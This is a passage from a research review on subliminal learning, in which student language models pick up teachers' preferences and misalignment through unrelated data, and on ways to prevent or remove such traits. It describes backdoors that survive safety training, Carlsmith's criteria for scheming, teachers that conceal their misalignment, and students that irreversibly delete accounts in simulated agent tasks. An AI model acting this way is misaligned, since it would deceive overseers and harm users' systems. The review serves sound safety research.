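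The preference in students trained on number lists may hold across different user messages, but it does not hold across different system prompts, so it is at most a narrow disposition. A user talking to the student under its default system prompt would still see the preference regularly. A company that wrote its own system prompt would probably never see it, and a safety tester who used a different system prompt from the one in training could wrongly conclude that nothing had been transmitted.

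### Inoculation prompts

A developer can also use the system prompt to prevent a trait from appearing later. In a method they call inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues add an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the system prompt during training, then remove it for testing. For example, they trained GPT-4.1 on math solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

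Tan and colleagues argue that the prompt makes the trait less surprising to the model. If the model already expects Spanish, it can predict the training text without learning to speak Spanish everywhere. They report that the method also reduces the transfer of a liking for owls through number lists, but they describe this result only as "signs of life".

For number lists from a prompted teacher, we can say more exactly why inoculation should work. Let *s*\* be the teacher's system prompt and *s* the prompt that accompanies the lists in the student's training. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

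*L*(θ) = constant + mean over *x* of KL(*p*₀(· | *x*, *s*\*) ‖ *p*_θ(· | *x*, *s*)),

where *p*₀ gives the base model's probabilities and *p*_θ the student's. The student starts as a copy of the base model. If *s* is the same as *s*\*, the two distributions are identical at the start, the divergence is already zero, and the average gradient is zero too. Apart from the effects of filtering and random variation in the sampled digits, the lists have nothing to teach. A prompt that merely resembles the teacher's should leave a small gradient, and the student should change only a little.

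Successful inoculation against owls is therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary student acquires. This is true whether the lists would otherwise have produced an output bias or a disposition. The wolf results also suggest a rival explanation, that changing the system prompt between training and test is enough to block the transfer. Training a student with an unrelated system prompt and testing it without that prompt would separate the two explanations. If this blocked the transfer as well as a prompt about owls did, the change of prompt would be enough to explain the result.

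Tan and colleagues compared how different training prompts affected the misalignment that GPT-4.1 learned directly from insecure code. They removed the prompts before testing the model. A prompt telling the model that it was malicious and evil greatly reduced its later misbehaviour, as did one that described subtle errors in its code. A similar prompt that only mentioned writing code did not reduce it, and neither did a meaningless string. In these experiments, a prompt had to describe the trait to reduce the misalignment.

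In a further experiment, a Qwen model was trained to write in capitals when its system prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt named it Bob. "You are Bob" was then about as effective at suppressing Spanish as an explicit instruction to speak it, though "You are Alice" was less effective at suppressing capitals. A model can evidently link a habit to a name in its system prompt, as the number-list students seem to have done with "Qwen".

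Inoculation doesn't remove everything the model has learned. Tan and colleagues found that system prompts about writing code could still bring out broad misalignment in models they had inoculated against it. They suggest these models may learn to express the trait only in response to a trigger, so normal behaviour under one system prompt is poor evidence that a trait is absent.

### Harmful behaviour after prose and mathematics

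Askin and colleagues kept the chat format fixed and changed the type of data that harmful teachers produced to train their students. The Llama students had an average misalignment rate of 57.6% after training on the teachers' filtered replies to varied everyday requests, but 25.6% after training on their mathematics solutions.

The mathematics students were trained on solutions to as many as 7,500 problems, whereas the other students were trained on at most five replies to each of 240 requests. The mathematics training also took about twice as many steps, and its solutions could be four times as long. A lack of training text therefore can't explain why mathematics transmitted less.

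Similarity to the test is a more plausible explanation. The everyday requests covered 29 topics, including health, finance and sport, and asked for the same four things as the test questions: advice, tutoring, a critique or a summary. A student trained on them therefore practised giving similar kinds of reply. Mathematics problems have little in common with questions about medication or training injuries, so they are a stricter test of transfer through unrelated data. The rate after mathematics was still 19 points above the untrained model's. There was no harmless teacher as a control, but this result suggests that some of the harmful tendency does not depend on the kind of training text.

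Askin and colleagues offer a related explanation based on divergence tokens, where a harmful teacher and a harmless one would choose different tokens. Mathematics solutions probably contain few of them, whereas replies to worried patients contain more, even after a filter has removed the harmful replies.

### The kind of request and the topic

Askin and colleagues compared the effects of topic and task, their term for the kind of request. They crossed three topics (medicine, sport and finance) with the four tasks, made each teacher harmful on only one of the twelve combinations, and tested every student on all twelve. Across three model families, misalignment spread more readily to a new topic than to a new task.

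The table gives misalignment rates for students trained on the full probabilities of four Qwen3-14B teachers for the everyday requests. All students in a column answered the same 400 test questions, so differences within a column aren't due to how much room the questions leave for harmful answers.

| Teacher harmful on | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
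| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 74.8 | 45.2 | 25.8 |
| Finance tutoring | 53.0 | 56.8 | 61.3 | 42.0 |
| Medical advice | 44.2 | 87.5 | 28.0 | 4.5 |
| Sports summaries | 8.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 24.5 |

On medical tutoring, the finance-tutoring teacher's student had a rate nearly nine points higher than the medical-advice teacher's student, so sharing the teacher's task mattered more there than sharing its topic. The gap is larger than the random variation from sampling 400 answers, which is about 2.5 points for each rate, but another training run might give a different gap. Topic also has some influence, since on medical advice the medical-tutoring teacher's student had a rate 18 points higher than the finance-tutoring teacher's student.

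The sports summaries are an exception to the pattern, because the student with the highest rate there learned from the finance-tutoring teacher, which shared neither topic nor task with the test. Teachers trained on harmful summaries were less misaligned overall, so their students may have had less misalignment to inherit. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, for example, teachers trained on harmful summaries averaged 24.2% over the twelve test sets, compared with 62.7% for teachers trained on harmful tutoring. Students trained on these teachers' sampled replies averaged 15.8% and 36.1%, respectively. For each of the four tasks, the students reached between 52% and 65% of their teachers' rate, so much of the difference between tasks was already present in the teachers. The students' averages differed much less by the teacher's topic, ranging from 25.0% to 28.4%.

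Askin and colleagues also compared task and topic in an artificial language, where every question has two coherent answers and they arbitrarily labelled one of them misaligned. This avoids the problem that summaries leave less room for harm than advice does. They trained a small model directly on the misaligned answers for one task in one domain, the equivalent of a topic. On the same task, the rate of misaligned answers rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. On other tasks, it rose by between about zero and 78 points. This supports the view that task matters more than topic, although the model had no teacher and the "misaligned" answers were harmless.

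A bias towards particular words does not easily explain the spread across topics. Bad lessons about investment and bad lessons about medicine use different vocabularies, but the student of a teacher that gave bad investment lessons often gave bad medical ones. The students seem to have acquired ways of responding, such as explaining things with unwarranted confidence or leaving out risks, and these are dispositions in the sense used here. Some of the dispositions are quite narrow. The medical-advice teacher's student gave misaligned sports summaries only 4.5% of the time. The finance-tutoring teacher's student did so 42.0% of the time on the same prompts, which shows that the prompts left room for harmful answers.

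### Separating the teacher from the text

In ordinary subliminal learning the teacher writes the training text, so its influence and the text's are difficult to separate. Askin and colleagues separated them by training students to match the teacher's probabilities on text that another model had written. The loss for a text *x* of *N* tokens is

*L* = Σᵢ KL(*p*_T(· | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) ‖ *p*_S(· | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)),

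where *p*_T and *p*_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. Nothing in the formula requires the teacher to have written *x*.

The researchers kept the probabilities from the medical-tutoring teacher in the table but replaced its replies with those of a model that was harmful on sports summaries. The student's rates of harmful behaviour were nearly the same as before, at 61.5% on medical tutoring, 76.0% on medical advice, 42.8% on finance tutoring and 26.5% on sports summaries. When they instead combined the sports-summary teacher's probabilities with the medical-tutoring teacher's replies, the student's rates stayed low on medical tutoring (5.0%), medical advice (20.8%) and finance tutoring (5.8%). In both cases, the student's pattern of harmful behaviour followed the model that supplied the probabilities, regardless of which model wrote the replies.

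Using replies from another model family reduced transfer only slightly. With a Qwen teacher, students averaged 62.4% on four sets of medical and finance questions when the replies came from Qwen, 59.9% when they came from OLMo and 58.9% when they came from Llama. Replacing the everyday requests with mathematics problems reduced transfer much more. Llama students that matched their teachers' probabilities averaged 71.5% after the everyday requests and 31.8% after 7,500 mathematics problems. In a smaller comparison with 2,000 problems, students averaged 28.0% with solutions written by the teachers and 21.8% with the correct solutions supplied with the problems. The supplied solutions contain no trace of a harmful teacher, so any transfer in that case must have come from the teacher's probabilities.

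Askin and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the teacher determines the direction of transfer and the data control its amount. The second half has good support, but the first is less general than it sounds, because the experiments that swapped the replies always used the same everyday requests. They show that the pattern doesn't depend on who wrote the replies to those requests, but not that a student would show the same pattern if it learned from the teacher through mathematics alone.

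The method also gives the student more information than a list of numbers would, because the teacher's full probabilities include the likelihood of harmful words that never appear in the text. Askin and colleagues partly addressed this with a version in which the student wrote its own replies and the teacher scored only the tokens the student had chosen. Llama students trained this way averaged 67.2% after the everyday requests and 24.5% after mathematics. In a separate test over all twelve combinations, removing misaligned replies before each training step barely changed the average (39.6% with filtering, 39.3% without). Training was therefore not simply reinforcing harmful replies that the student already gave occasionally.

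### Harmful students under another system prompt

None of these experiments shows whether a misaligned student would behave normally under an unfamiliar system prompt. Nief and colleagues studied only preferences for animals, trees and bands, and left other traits for future work. Askin and colleagues used the same chat format in training and testing, so their students' behavior could have depended on a trigger that was present in every test.

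Misalignment may not have the kind of trigger that the wolf results would lead us to expect. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer of animal preferences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Askin and colleagues found substantial transfer of misalignment in the same model, so the two traits may depend on different conditions. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with insecure code, misalignment persisted after an unrelated system prompt was removed, although those models learned directly from harmful examples.

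A simple experiment would be to train Llama students on a harmful teacher's mathematics solutions under one system prompt, then test them under several others alongside students of a harmless teacher. If the two groups differed only under the original prompt, the harmful tendency would depend on context as much as the preference for wolves does. If the harmful teacher's students remained more harmful under every prompt, that would be much stronger evidence of a stable disposition than any of the animal students provide.

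## Whether the trait survives later training

Developers often fine-tune a model more than once, and each round changes the weights that produce the trait. Training on data unrelated to the trait might make it fade by accident, or a developer might try to remove it. In either case the trait could come back, because training can stop a behaviour from appearing without undoing the change that caused it. There is good evidence that deliberate training can remove harmful behaviour, but much less on whether traits fade by accident or what happens afterwards.

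### Influence that outlasts the data

A teacher can go on influencing a student after the student has stopped training on its lists. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, traced this influence to the optimizer. AdamW doesn't follow each gradient separately. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, called momentum:

*m*ₜ = β*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)*g*ₜ.

Here *g*ₜ is the gradient at step *t*, and β is usually 0.9. The optimizer moves the weights along *m*ₜ after rescaling each parameter. If we ignore the rescaling, a gradient has 10% of its effect immediately, 9% at the next step, 8.1% at the step after that, and so on. After the student finishes training on the owl teacher's lists, the last gradients from them are still in the average, so they keep moving the weights while the student trains on something else.

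Xu trained two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one on numbers from an owl-biased teacher and the other on numbers from the base model, then copied only the momentum from the owl run into the neutral run. This did not immediately change the neutral student's weights or answers. But as it trained on further data from neither teacher, its weights drifted increasingly far from those of a neutral student that had not received the momentum. Copying the weights and momentum together reproduced almost all of the difference between the two runs, while copying the weights alone did not. Testing a student as soon as it finishes training on the owl-biased teacher's numbers would therefore miss part of their influence.

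This matters mainly within a single continuous training run. With β at 0.9, only about 8% of a gradient's effect remains to be applied after 24 steps. Developers often start a new round of fine-tuning with an empty optimizer state, and they usually publish only a model's weights.

### Later data can reverse the effect

Xu also found that the same owl lists can make a student more or less inclined towards owls, depending on what it trains on next. Xu gave the owl student and its neutral twin the same further training, then scored each by the log-likelihood of the target word minus that of a reference word. The effect of the owl lists is the owl student's score minus its twin's, so any effect of the further training that both students share cancels out.

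Xu first designed three continuations. Two pushed the students in opposite directions, chosen with the help of the measurement itself, and the third pushed at right angles to both. Over seven random seeds, the average effects of the owl lists were −0.658 and +0.658 for the opposite continuations and +0.008 for the right-angled one. An effect of +0.658 means that the target word's likelihood relative to the reference word was about 1.9 times as high in the owl student as in its twin, and −0.658 means it was about half as high. The symmetry is unsurprising, since the opposite continuations were near mirror images. In Llama-3.2-1B, the opposite continuations gave smaller effects (−0.131 and +0.090), and the right-angled one again fell between them (−0.017).

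An approximation explains how the sign can change:

Δ ≈ *p* · *A*.

*A* is the difference between the two runs' weights and optimizer averages when the lists end. *p* is the sensitivity of the final score to a small change in each of those values, given the training that follows. If the owl lists leave the runs differing by 2 along one direction, that same difference changes the final score by +0.6 when later training gives the direction a sensitivity of 0.3, and by −0.6 when the sensitivity is −0.3.

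The engineered continuations show only that a reversal is possible. Xu therefore also gave each of the seven Qwen pairs six ordinary continuations with randomly scheduled data. The owl lists raised the target word's relative likelihood in 29 of the 42 cases and lowered it in 13. The approximation correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 42 cases, whereas always guessing an increase would have been right in 29. But forecasting a student's behaviour this way requires knowing the student's later training. When Xu used only the first one, two or four of the eight later updates, the predictions were worse than simple baselines.

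A stable preference for owls should not reverse after eight updates on ordinary data, so these students are better described as carrying a trace whose effect is not yet fixed. But the trace was very weak, and in the Llama runs the owl lists had almost no effect on the measured likelihoods before the further training began. The main models have only 0.5 and 1 billion weights, the longest continuation was sixteen updates, and Xu measured likelihoods rather than sampling answers. The results may not apply to a student that already names the cat in 87% of its answers.

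They also provide little evidence about whether the trait fades gradually. When Xu extended the Llama continuations from eight updates to sixteen, the differences between the engineered routes grew in all nine seeds tested. A better test would be to train a student with a strong owl preference and a neutral twin on the same thousands of unrelated documents and track the gap between them. If the students' own base model wrote the documents, training on them could act as a second round of subliminal learning and pull both students back towards the base model. Documents written by people or by an unrelated model should have much less of this effect.

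### Retraining harmful models

Askin and colleagues tried to remove misalignment deliberately. They trained models to give harmful answers in one of twelve combinations of topic and task, then trained them further on 4,100 harmless answers from one of the twelve. In most cases the misalignment rate on a broad set of questions fell almost to zero. The harmless answers did not have to match the harmful ones in topic or task. Training on good sports summaries could correct a model that had learned to give bad medical lessons, even though misalignment spreads unevenly from one task to another.

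Askin and colleagues also trained the harmful model as a student of the original, aligned model, using the everyday requests from their transmission experiments. The harmful model's misalignment rate fell back to near the original's whether it learned from the teacher's sampled replies, the teacher's full probabilities or the teacher's scores for the student's own replies.

A harder test used 800 of the harmful examples that had misaligned the student. The student learned to match the aligned teacher's probabilities at each position in these texts. Because the teacher assigns low probability to the harmful continuations, the student learns to do the same, even though the texts are harmful. The table gives average misalignment rates, in per cent, on medical and financial questions.

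| Model | Before realignment | Aligned teacher, everyday requests | Aligned teacher, harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Alignment was easier to restore than misalignment was to transmit. In the transmission experiments, harmful Llama teachers averaged 52.1% over the twelve test sets, and students that learned from their full probabilities reached only 39.9%. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive safety training may make it easier for them to return to harmless behaviour. They also suggest that the everyday requests may convey aligned behaviour better than misaligned behaviour.

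All of the realigned models had learned directly from harmful answers, so the results apply to transmitted misalignment only by inference. The inference is fairly strong for students trained on everyday requests. Their misalignment is weaker than their teachers' and spreads across tasks in a similar way, so the same retraining should work at least as well. The inference is weaker for students trained on number lists, because they may show the trait only under the system prompt used in training, and retraining under another prompt might not remove it.

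### Alignment training and an inherited disposition

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, come closer to testing whether alignment training removes what a student got from its teacher. They used 22 short scenarios to make one version of Qwen3-32B more willing to accept harm to people and another less willing. These teachers and the unmodified model then answered science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and used them to train students whose base models differed from the teachers'.

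The students then took ManagerBench, a test in which an AI agent must choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. Among Qwen2.5-7B students, the one with the harm-avoiding teacher avoided the harm in 58.7% of cases, compared with 31.0% for the one with the harm-accepting teacher. Tang and Yen call such a lasting difference imprinting. The effect was weaker when the teachers were Mistral models. On two tests of compliance with harmful requests, the students' results did not differ consistently by teacher.

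Unlike number lists, worked answers contain ordinary prose, so a teacher's attitude might affect its word choice in ways that other models can also pick up. That could explain why the transfer did not need a shared base model. Part of the signal lay in divergence tokens, which made up roughly 2% of the positions in the modified teachers' answers. Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap between these teachers' students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model. The gap also remained when another model rewrote the answers, although its size varied.

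Tang and Yen next trained some of the students with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. One version used general safety examples, and a targeted version used scenarios like those in ManagerBench. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each student avoided harm.

| Student | Teacher | No further training | General preference training | Targeted preference training |
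|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unmodified | 45.6 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Unmodified | 44.7 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 65.5 | 55.0 |

Preference training made every student more likely to avoid harm, but the students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less likely to do so than the others. For Qwen2.5-7B, general preference training barely changed the difference. Before the training, the odds of avoiding harm were 1.9 times as high for the unmodified teacher's student as for the harm-accepting teacher's student, and afterwards they were 1.7 times as high. For Granite, the ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.4, so much of the inherited difference disappeared.

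A developer may care more about how often the final model avoids harm than about the remaining gap between students. After general preference training, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm more often than the unmodified teacher's student had before that training. But some of the improvement came from general caution. In control cases where only property was at risk, the same student chose the practical option 75% of the time, down from 93%. The new training seems to have made the student more cautious without fully removing the trait it got from its teacher.

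Safety training can also backfire. When Tang and Yen trained the students directly on written safety answers, all four avoided harm in less than 8% of cases and complied with at least 60% of the requests in one test of harmful compliance. Their accuracy on held-out science questions also fell sharply. The gap between the two teachers' students almost vanished because both groups' rates of avoiding harm were near zero. A smaller gap is therefore evidence of the trait's removal only if the students' behaviour has also improved.

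The surviving difference seems at odds with Askin and colleagues' near-complete realignment, but the two experiments used different remedies. Askin and colleagues' students learned from the model they had started as, on requests similar to those in the test. Tang and Yen used preference pairs to push students towards safer choices, without training them on an original model's replies. Training the imprinted students on the replies of their own untouched base models would help to show whether this explains the different results.

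### Removing a direction from the weights

Retraining requires a developer to know what to correct. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents STIFLE, a method meant to find and remove a transmitted trait that nobody has identified. It relies on the idea that a teacher's trait affects all of the teacher's data in much the same way, while each task requires different skills.

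One teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on each. The change in a copy's weights is Δⱼ. If Δ̄ is the average change and *S* is the matrix of variances and covariances between the changes, the estimated trait direction is

*û* = *S*⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖*S*⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Suppose the trait adds about 1 to every update along one direction, with a variance of 0.01, while a skill adds 3 on average along another, with a variance of 4. The average update points mostly towards the skill. If the two vary independently, multiplying the average update by *S*⁻¹ divides each average by its variance, which gives 100 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

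To edit a student whose weights have changed by Δ, Egan and colleagues compute

θ(*α*) = θ_base + Δ − *α*⟨Δ, *û*⟩*û*.

Setting *α* = 0 leaves the student as it is, and setting *α* = 1 removes its entire change along *û*. This resembles Blank and colleagues' removal of a steering vector, but it alters the weights and doesn't require knowing the trait beforehand.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B students with rank-8 adapters and teachers with a preference for a particular animal. Egan and colleagues created data for ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names, and summaries of news stories. For each student, they estimated *û* from the other nine tasks, without using the student's own weights. In the cases they show, some value of *α* between 0 and 1 reduced the animal preference to the base model's level while preserving task performance.

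A much larger edit brought the preference back. At edit sizes between about 1 and 5, the student named the animal again and its task performance dropped sharply. Between 5 and 8, it mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions and questions about its least favourite animal. This is surprising because values above 1 reverse the student's original change along *û*. If that direction simply made the animal more likely, reversing it should suppress the animal further. The preference returned because the edit was too strong, not because of later training, so we can't tell from this result whether a properly edited student would relapse.

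Egan and colleagues propose using the large edit to discover what the trait is. A developer who notices suspiciously many references to owls in the output then writes a test for them and chooses the smallest *α* at which the trait no longer shows up. That test could miss a preference that appears under a different system prompt, or the sort of negativity that the MIT team found in students' weights but not in their answers.

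The method also relies on the trait affecting every dataset more consistently than any useful skill does. Transfer in the experiments was uneven, with the whale preference passing through news summaries at close to 100% and the giraffe preference not at all. Egan and colleagues argue that an inconsistently transmitted trait is also less dangerous, because students won't reliably acquire it. This is reasonable for a trait that should appear everywhere, but a trait that appears only in rare circumstances could still do harm, and they leave such conditional traits to future work.

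Removing a single direction may not be enough to remove broader misbehaviour. In the small artificial-language model that Askin and colleagues trained, adding one direction to an aligned version's activations reduced its aligned answers from 96% to 23%, but subtracting that direction from a misaligned version raised its aligned answers only from 55% to 64%. Although the direction came from activations and not from STIFLE, the result is a reason not to assume that a method which works for animal preferences will also work for misalignment.

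### Preventing the trait from forming

It may be easier to stop a student from acquiring a trait than to remove it later. Yanagisawa and colleagues propose a method they call liminal training, which penalises the student early on for departing from the base model's predictions. At time *t* it minimises

*L*(*t*) = prediction error + λ(*t*) KL(*p*_base ‖ *p*_student).

The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes over the data and then falls steadily to zero, so the student can learn more freely from the data towards the end.

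On number lists, ordinary training raised the probability of the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. The smaller rise may only mean that the student learned almost nothing from the lists. Worked mathematics solutions provide a better test because they also teach a useful skill. On these, liminal training reduced the average rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, while reducing the gain in accuracy on mathematics problems only from 23.0 to 22.2. The protection was incomplete for Gemma-3-4B, where the animal's probability still rose by 4.1 points.

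The timing of the penalty gives some evidence about when traits form. In a related experiment, a student was trained on mathematics solutions written in French and tested on questions written in English. French is visible in the data, so this isn't subliminal learning in the strict sense. Under ordinary training, the student answered in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over the course of training. When Yanagisawa and colleagues applied the penalty only during the first pass, the average was 7.3%, close to the untrained model's 5.5%, even though the student trained on the French solutions for two more passes without the penalty.

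When the penalty came only in the final pass, the average was 39.1%. Yanagisawa and colleagues conclude that a late penalty is less effective, but their average is biased against it because it includes the first two passes, before the penalty began. The proportion of French answers at the end of training would better show whether the late penalty removed the habit. The student with the late penalty also solved fewer of the mathematics problems, 42.0% compared with 56.4% for the student with the early one.

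Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment but could not do so reliably, so liminal training is promising for preferences and stylistic habits but untested for harmful behaviour.

### Backdoors and the risk of return

Research on backdoors gives reason for caution when later training appears to remove a trait. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them. According to Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains against it. They persisted most in the largest models, and adversarial training sometimes taught a model to hide the behaviour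 instead of losing it. Tang and Yen note that in 2025 De Muri and colleagues built backdoors that also survive distillation into a student model.

Unlike these backdoors, most subliminally transmitted traits have no deliberately built trigger. If a student gives harmful answers to ordinary requests, retraining on ordinary requests can correct them, as it did for Askin and colleagues' models. A backdoored model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent, so training without the trigger has little bad behavior to correct.

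Students trained on number lists can acquire a trigger by accident. Nief and colleagues' student preferred wolves under the Qwen system prompt but lost almost all of that preference under others. In the earlier rank-1 example, the adapter pushed the student forty times as far along the direction *b* for "Qwen" as for "ChatGPT". The gradient with respect to *b* scales with that push, so the same error signal would change *b* only a fortieth as much under the ChatGPT prompt as under the Qwen prompt. The error signal would probably also be weaker, because the student hardly mentions wolves under the ChatGPT prompt. A developer could retrain the student with that prompt, find no preference for wolves, and leave the preference under the Qwen prompt largely intact.

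Researchers could check for this by retraining a wolf student under one system prompt and testing it under the other. They could also test whether a realigned model retains some of its misalignment by giving a few harmful examples to it and to a model that was never misaligned. If the realigned model became harmful much faster, realignment had probably suppressed the tendency without removing it.

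### Disturbing the trait and letting go

In a philosophical article about emotion and character in AI, Zare proposes a more general test for whether a behaviour reflects a stable disposition, but has not run it. Researchers would keep pushing a model's internal activations away from their usual state for some time, then stop and observe whether the model returned to its earlier behaviour in new situations that did not repeat the original prompt or reward.

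Zare points out that a return by itself means little, because any system drifts back once the disturbance ends. The test therefore needs a control that starts with the same behavior for a different reason. For an owl student, the control could be the base model with a system prompt that makes it name the owl equally often. Researchers could steer both models away from owls during a long conversation, then stop steering and ask about animals in unfamiliar ways. The earlier answers would stay in the conversation and might still influence both models. If the student returned to owls sooner or more consistently than the prompted model, its preference would be more stable. If both recovered equally, the test would not distinguish them.

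Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so this version can't show whether a trait survives training. The same design would work with training in place of steering. Researchers could train an owl student until it named the owl no more often than the base model, then continue training it on neutral data and check whether the preference returned. Putting a second model that never had the owl preference through the same two stages would show how much of any increase came from the training itself. Comparing the owl student with one trained directly to answer "owl" would show whether a transmitted preference recovers any better than a memorised answer.

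Zare also warns that recovery doesn't make a disposition good, since a harmful one can be just as stable. Recovery also wouldn't show that the student was resisting training for the sake of a goal. The preference might return because retraining had suppressed it without removing it, and training on neutral data undid the suppression.

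## Whether the trait could be a goal, and what scheming would require

A student that goes back to naming owls after retraining may do so out of habit. Scheming would require the student to behave well during retraining on purpose, because it expected to act on its preference later.

### What scheming requires

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a schemer as a model with three features. It has situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is a model in training and knows what the training rewards. It has a goal that extends beyond the current episode, the period over which training pushes it to get good results. And it performs well in training because it expects this to bring more power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

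Carlsmith also assumes that the model is goal-directed, meaning it makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives. Much bad behaviour falls short of scheming. A model that tells evaluators what they want to hear may only be seeking a high score on the current task. A model can also deceive people, or pursue a goal its developers never intended, without treating training as a way to gain power. Carlsmith's estimate of roughly 25% for scheming applies to advanced models that are already goal-directed and aware of their situation, so it is not an estimate for an owl student.

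The student doesn't need to get all of this from its teacher, because it already has its base model's knowledge of AI training and whatever ability to plan that model has. The number lists would only have to supply a suitable goal, and Carlsmith argues that a very wide variety of goals could motivate scheming, since power is useful for most of them. A student that wanted the world to contain as many owls as possible, now and in the future, would have a reason to pass its safety tests, while one that merely tends to bring up owls would not.

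### The case for a transmitted goal

The strongest case that the trait could be a goal starts from Blank and colleagues' finding that the student learns much of the shift that a trait prompt causes in the teacher's activations. If a teacher's goal causes a similar shift during unrelated work, number lists could transmit the goal in the same way. The trait need not be a favourite word for this argument to hold. In Morgulis and Hewitt's *Subliminal Steering*, the bias enters the teacher as a vector in its hidden activations, and the phrase that expresses the bias is only a by-product.

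Some of what students learn is more complicated than a roughly constant shift, which may seem too simple to amount to a goal. Dubiński and colleagues created an arbitrary function, a small network with random weights that turns four integers into four others, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of it. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday requests. They removed all digits and any words connected with the task from this text, then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on it.

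The student predicted 38% of the variance in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A steering vector optimised directly for the task did as well as the student on ordinary inputs, at 39%. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector's score fell to 11%, but the student's fell only to 29%. The student had evidently learned something that a single vector added at one layer could not reproduce.

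This result is fragile. With two other random networks, the students did slightly worse than a linear formula. A student that trained on the teacher's sampled words, without the probabilities, learned to answer with four integers but did not learn the function.

Dubiński and colleagues also transmitted a conditional rule, which matters here because a schemer must act differently when it believes someone is watching. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for number lists. The students answered in French 23.5% of the time after a female name and never after a male name or no name. For female names that the teachers had not seen in training, the rate was 20.2%. A student trained only on sampled numbers needed 4.5 million lists and reached 17.0% at best.

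A teacher that hides its misalignment could still pass it on, since whatever produces the misalignment may also affect the teacher's harmless outputs. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that students of teachers trained to conceal a trait admitted to it more often than the teachers did. A filter for harmful text would remove little from such a teacher's data.

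Subliminal learning could also make one of Carlsmith's scenarios easier. He considers a model that is too weak to gain power itself but might influence its successor's values, which he regards as an indirect route with many obstacles. If the developer trained the successor on the older model's output, some of this influence might occur without any effort by the older model. But the two would probably have to share a base model, and successive generations often don't.

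These results make it plausible that a goal could be transmitted. But the researchers didn't first establish in any of the experiments that the teacher was goal-directed, so the results don't show that a goal passes through data the way a preference or a rule does.

### What a stated ambition shows

A misaligned student, asked for one wish, might reply that it would like to rule the world. It can say this without making a plan, giving anything up or hiding anything. Its base model learned from many stories with villains in them, and a shift towards the way villains talk would be enough to produce the reply. Such a shift could be a broad disposition and still not affect what the student does when given a task.

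The student's frankness also counts against scheming, because a model that understood its situation and wanted power would have a good reason not to tell an evaluator. But a student might inherit a goal without the ability to conceal it. The student's stated wish is therefore compatible with a goal but is little evidence of one. Another reason for caution is that the self-descriptions of Kim and Choi's students shifted measurably while their choices hardly changed.

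Transmission is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* compares how much training raised the probability of each of 30 answers, such as 30 colours or 30 cities. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, training on data from a teacher that loves emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". The 75.3% figure exaggerates the imprecision, because the teacher's favourite still gained the most in about a quarter of cases, compared with the one in thirty expected by chance.

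If goals pass in the same way, a student might end up with a goal close to its teacher's but not identical. That would make it harder for a model to preserve its own goal in a successor. It would be less reassuring to a developer, because an approximate goal can motivate scheming as well as an exact one can.

### Students that act

A model's actions are better evidence of a goal than its answers. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks where the correct action was to delete an account or file. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as recording test results. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete" or "remove", and trained students on the rest.

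The students were given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had unusual login activity. They could inspect the account first, and their tool calls took effect in a simulated system. The students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions.

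Two further results suggest a changed habit rather than a goal of destroying things. When the task explicitly forbade destruction, the students destroyed something in at most 3% of trials in every test but one, where the rate was 14.1%. They also chose destruction much less often when they had more alternatives. In a version where students only had to write a plan, their first choice was destructive 82.7% of the time with one harmless alternative and 35.5% with the full menu. The untrained model's rate fell from 77.2% to 1.2%. A student that wanted to delete accounts would have little reason to choose a report-writing tool instead. But a weak goal that gives way to instructions could produce similar results, and the tests did not reward students for finding another way to destroy something.

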